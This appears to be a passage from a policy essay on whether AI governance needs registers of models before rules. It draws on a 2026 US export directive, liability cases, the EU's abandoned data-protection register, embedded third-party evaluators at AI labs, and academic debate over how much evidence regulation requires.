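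A limited version of aviation's bargain could work for AI. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer for an unintentional failure in a test if the developer reported it within ten days and kept the logs. The promise would have to exclude serious harm and leave victims free to sue. Otherwise, a company whose carelessness hurt people could escape the consequences by reporting it quickly.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report of a missed instruction could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Developers might still share the details confidentially with a regulator and each other, as long as the regulator published enough for everyone else to avoid the same mistake.

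## Whether rules must wait for records

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable AI models away from their users, although the country had no register of AI models. So an authority can sometimes act on something without a systematic record of it. Courts, data protection agencies and visiting inspectors also work without registers, and each has different difficulties as a result.

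### Two models withdrawn overnight

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, as Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers could then volunteer unreleased models for government review. The order said that nothing in it authorized a compulsory licence.

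Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. Both models were offline by that night, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The Commerce Department needed only the names of one company and two products to do this, and Anthropic had publicized all three itself. The department already had legal powers over exports. Only a handful of American companies build such models, and the officials who deal with them know them all.

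A different missing record made the directive affect more people than necessary. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled the models for every customer. Presumably Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. A list of users' nationalities would have let Americans keep their access, though many people would object to a chatbot company having one.

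The directive did not explain the security concern. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to warnings about vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of its models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June without publishing findings that would let an outsider choose between these explanations.

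Other developers adjusted quickly. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The administration cleared a broad release in July. It reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

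The case is strong evidence against the claim that rules must wait for records, at least where the developers are few and well known. But acting without records caused problems. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that the government intervened in one company after another without clear rules, which left the industry very uncertain. A developer could not look up which models the government had stopped or why. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this wide discretion as the administration's usual way of governing.

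The missing record was of the government's own decisions, so a register of models would not have solved this problem. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The statements sent to French landowners served a similar purpose.

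### Courts that find out afterwards

Liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, has always worked without a list of everything that might cause harm. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal did not need a register to identify the company responsible, because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website.

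In larger cases a court can order the parties to keep or produce records. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI told the company to keep conversation logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, goes further for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Italy's tax agency puts similar pressure on the owners of ghost buildings.

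Courts still rely on someone to bring a case. A job applicant who never learns that a program rejected their application will not sue, and a factory owner whose customer was an anonymous AI agent would not know whom to sue. Compensation also comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for a wrong fare, but if a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer too little. Liability can replace a register where victims know what happened, can name the responsible party and can be fully compensated with money.

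### Europe abolishes a register

The European Union tried a general register for a digital technology and later gave it up. Its 1995 Data Protection Directive required organizations, with some exceptions, to notify a national authority before they processed personal data by computer. The notice gave the organization's name and address, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU, and a general description of security. Each authority kept a register of these notices, and anyone could inspect most of their contents.

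The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, abolished the duty. Its Recital 89, part of the preamble, gives two reasons. Notification took organizations time and money, and it "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital calls the duty indiscriminate and says lawmakers should replace it with procedures aimed at the processing most likely to put people's rights at high risk.

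| Under the 1995 directive | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Notify the authority before processing begins | Keep an internal record and show it to the authority on request, with a partial exemption for organizations with fewer than 250 employees |
| The authority checks in advance any processing likely to present specific risks | The organization assesses high-risk processing itself, and consults the authority if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
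| No general duty to report data breaches | Report most breaches within 72 hours |
| Each country sets its own penalties | Fines up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU made its rules on personal data stricter while it abolished the central register. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it did not need a register to know that Meta ran Facebook. A register was also not enough to protect data, since organizations could file accurate notices and still handle data badly. US agencies have also shown little interest in forms that few people read, and leave many fields of their AI inventory blank.

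However, Recital 89 states lawmakers' conclusions but offers no measurements. The GDPR raised penalties when it ended notification, so its results since 2018 cannot show what a register combined with high fines would have achieved. Under the law, organizations still keep records, which an official can read when there is a reason to.

Registers have since returned for one part of the same industry, the data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. People who dislike how a bank uses their data can complain to the bank, but most people could not name a single broker that holds their address. Vermont passed a law in 2018 that requires brokers to register with the state every year, and California followed in 2019. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to file a single request for every registered broker to delete their data, which would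 be impossible without the register.

### Sending people instead of forms

An authority that distrusts the forms it receives can send an inspector to check them. AI companies have begun to admit outside inspectors voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasons. Some information relevant to safety would help criminals or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it, and the evaluators report their conclusions to the public.

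The arrangement gives six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The first large result was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff did the work over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They took no payment. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was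 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80 percent of the speed-up.

None of the registers now in force has a field for this number, and a legislator drafting a form in 2024 would probably not have thought to include one. Inspectors can change their questions when they learn something unexpected, so inspection is especially useful while nobody knows what to ask.

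The findings are harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to say this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but a second team without access still could not repeat the work.

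OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four organizations and agreed a separate scope with each. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the terms. Two of the assessors have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

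| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Samples of models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction |
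| Transluce, for six weeks | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Results on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company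 has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have more power. American examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, and their agencies can order the bank to change what it does. METR and the assessors at OpenAI see only what the companies have agreed to show them and cannot order changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could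 support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

A government that uses inspectors can do without a register of its own, but the inspectors still need records that somebody else has kept. Bank examiners read ledgers, and METR read Anthropic's data on compute and test scores. At a company that kept no logs, inspectors would have little to work with besides interviews.

### Rules that make their own records

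The timing claim has the weakest support in these cases. Legislators usually create a record by passing a rule that requires one, as Virginia's assembly did with land surveys. Authorities learn of data breaches because the GDPR requires organizations to report them, and California's developers publish risk assessments because SB 53 requires it. In each case the rule came before the record or at the same time.

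A record that depends on a rule can also disappear with it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which ended the reports on computing clusters. The revocation also ended a duty on frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). When the administration became alarmed about a model seventeen months later, it had no compulsory test reports to consult. Voluntary agreements are at least as fragile, since a company can decline to renew them.

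American chemical regulation shows that compiling a list first can accomplish little when the regulator has weak powers to act on it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to compile an inventory of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use, but the inventory didn't record which ones were dangerous. To require tests of a chemical, the agency generally had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which it often could not do without tests. Over the next four decades, the agency required tests of about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five. In 2016 Congress made it much easier for the agency to order tests.

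### How much evidence is enough

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can delay AI regulation indefinitely. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s both called for more research to delay regulation. The three also argue that the available evidence on AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The paper proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for such rules, including the registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

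In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for the approach that Casper and colleagues criticize. They support testing before release, more transparency from developers, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers, and they do not ask governments to wait. Bommasani's colleagues on the paper include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had proposed a national model register with Hadfield two years earlier.

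Advocates of evidence-based policy worry more about limits on what developers may build or release. They usually ask about marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the harm people could already do with a search engine or a textbook. A rule written without that knowledge may burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones. For example, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations.

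The two camps would accept much of the same evidence for a duty to report. Casper and colleagues think a serious possibility of harm is enough, since reporting is a fairly light burden and helps to show whether the harm is real. Bommasani and colleagues would probably agree, but for a ban or a licence, their side would want evidence that a model adds appreciably to a danger and that the restriction would reduce it. This need not mean waiting until people are harmed. The expert group that advised California on frontier models in 2025, which Cuéllar helped to lead, also counted simulations and adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as evidence.

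The two sides still disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues' warning also applies to the records-first thesis, because a company could welcome a register as a way to postpone any limit on its models. A legislature could guard against this by deciding in advance what will follow from a finding. For example, if tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the law might bar the developer from releasing it until the safeguards pass a further test. Such a limit would take effect without the new political fight that Casper's side would otherwise have to win, and only when there is the evidence that the other side requires.

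### When the record has to come first

These cases suggest a rough criterion. The need for a record before a rule is greater when there are more things to govern, when they move more easily, and when it is harder to find who is responsible for them.

| Case | Number | Movement | Finding the responsible party | Did the authority need a register first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 withdrawal | Two models | The company ran both itself | Easy | No |
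| Air Canada's chatbot | One | None | Easy | No |
| Ordinary processing of personal data | Millions of operations | Data is easy to copy | Usually easy | The EU decided not |
| Data brokers | Hundreds | Data is easy to copy | Hard | Yes, for a single deletion request |
| Land in Ohio | Tens of thousands of parcels | None | Hard where boundaries were vague | No, but prior surveys went with far fewer disputes |
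| AI chips | Millions | They fit in a suitcase | Hard after a resale | Not to prosecute, but probably to find most missing chips |
| AI agents | Potentially millions | They can copy themselves | Often very hard | Probably, at least of the people behind them |

Personal data fits the criterion poorly. It scores high on number and movement, so the criterion predicts a register, but the EU abolished the one it had. The case of data brokers suggests a reason. Their data is no more mobile than a bank's, and there are far fewer brokers than ordinary businesses, but the people affected cannot find them. The difficulty of finding the responsible party therefore seems to matter most. Large numbers and easy movement matter mainly when they make that party harder to find, as when a chip has passed through three resellers.

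The amount of work inspection takes also depends on how many things must be inspected. METR's study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Studying five frontier developers in the same depth would take about 138 person-weeks, which three people could manage in a year. Studying the 2,200 services and applications on China's two lists would take 60,500 person-weeks, or more than 1,200 people for a year. An authority with that many to govern needs some record to choose which ones to inspect.

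The criterion also depends on what a government counts. England's land tax needed no cadastre partly because Parliament dealt only with counties. Likewise, an AI law that holds a few cloud companies responsible for their customers would need a much shorter register than one that deals with each customer directly. The criterion does not predict whether a government will use its records, as Ensenada's survey shows.

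The criterion should probably also include the severity of the possible harm. The Commerce Department could name Anthropic's models because the company had announced them. A model that a developer uses only internally has an equally obvious owner, but officials may not know that it exists until something goes wrong. They can wait for a complaint if the worst they fear is a wrong fare, but they need to know about a model beforehand if they fear the theft of one that can break into power stations. This is a reason to require developers to report such models in advance, even when there are only five developers.

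The number of developers will probably grow beyond five. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build models as capable as the two that the government withdrew, and some will publish the weights. A directive to one company would then achieve little. It would be easier for a government to start a register while the list of developers is short than to wait until it no longer knows them by name.
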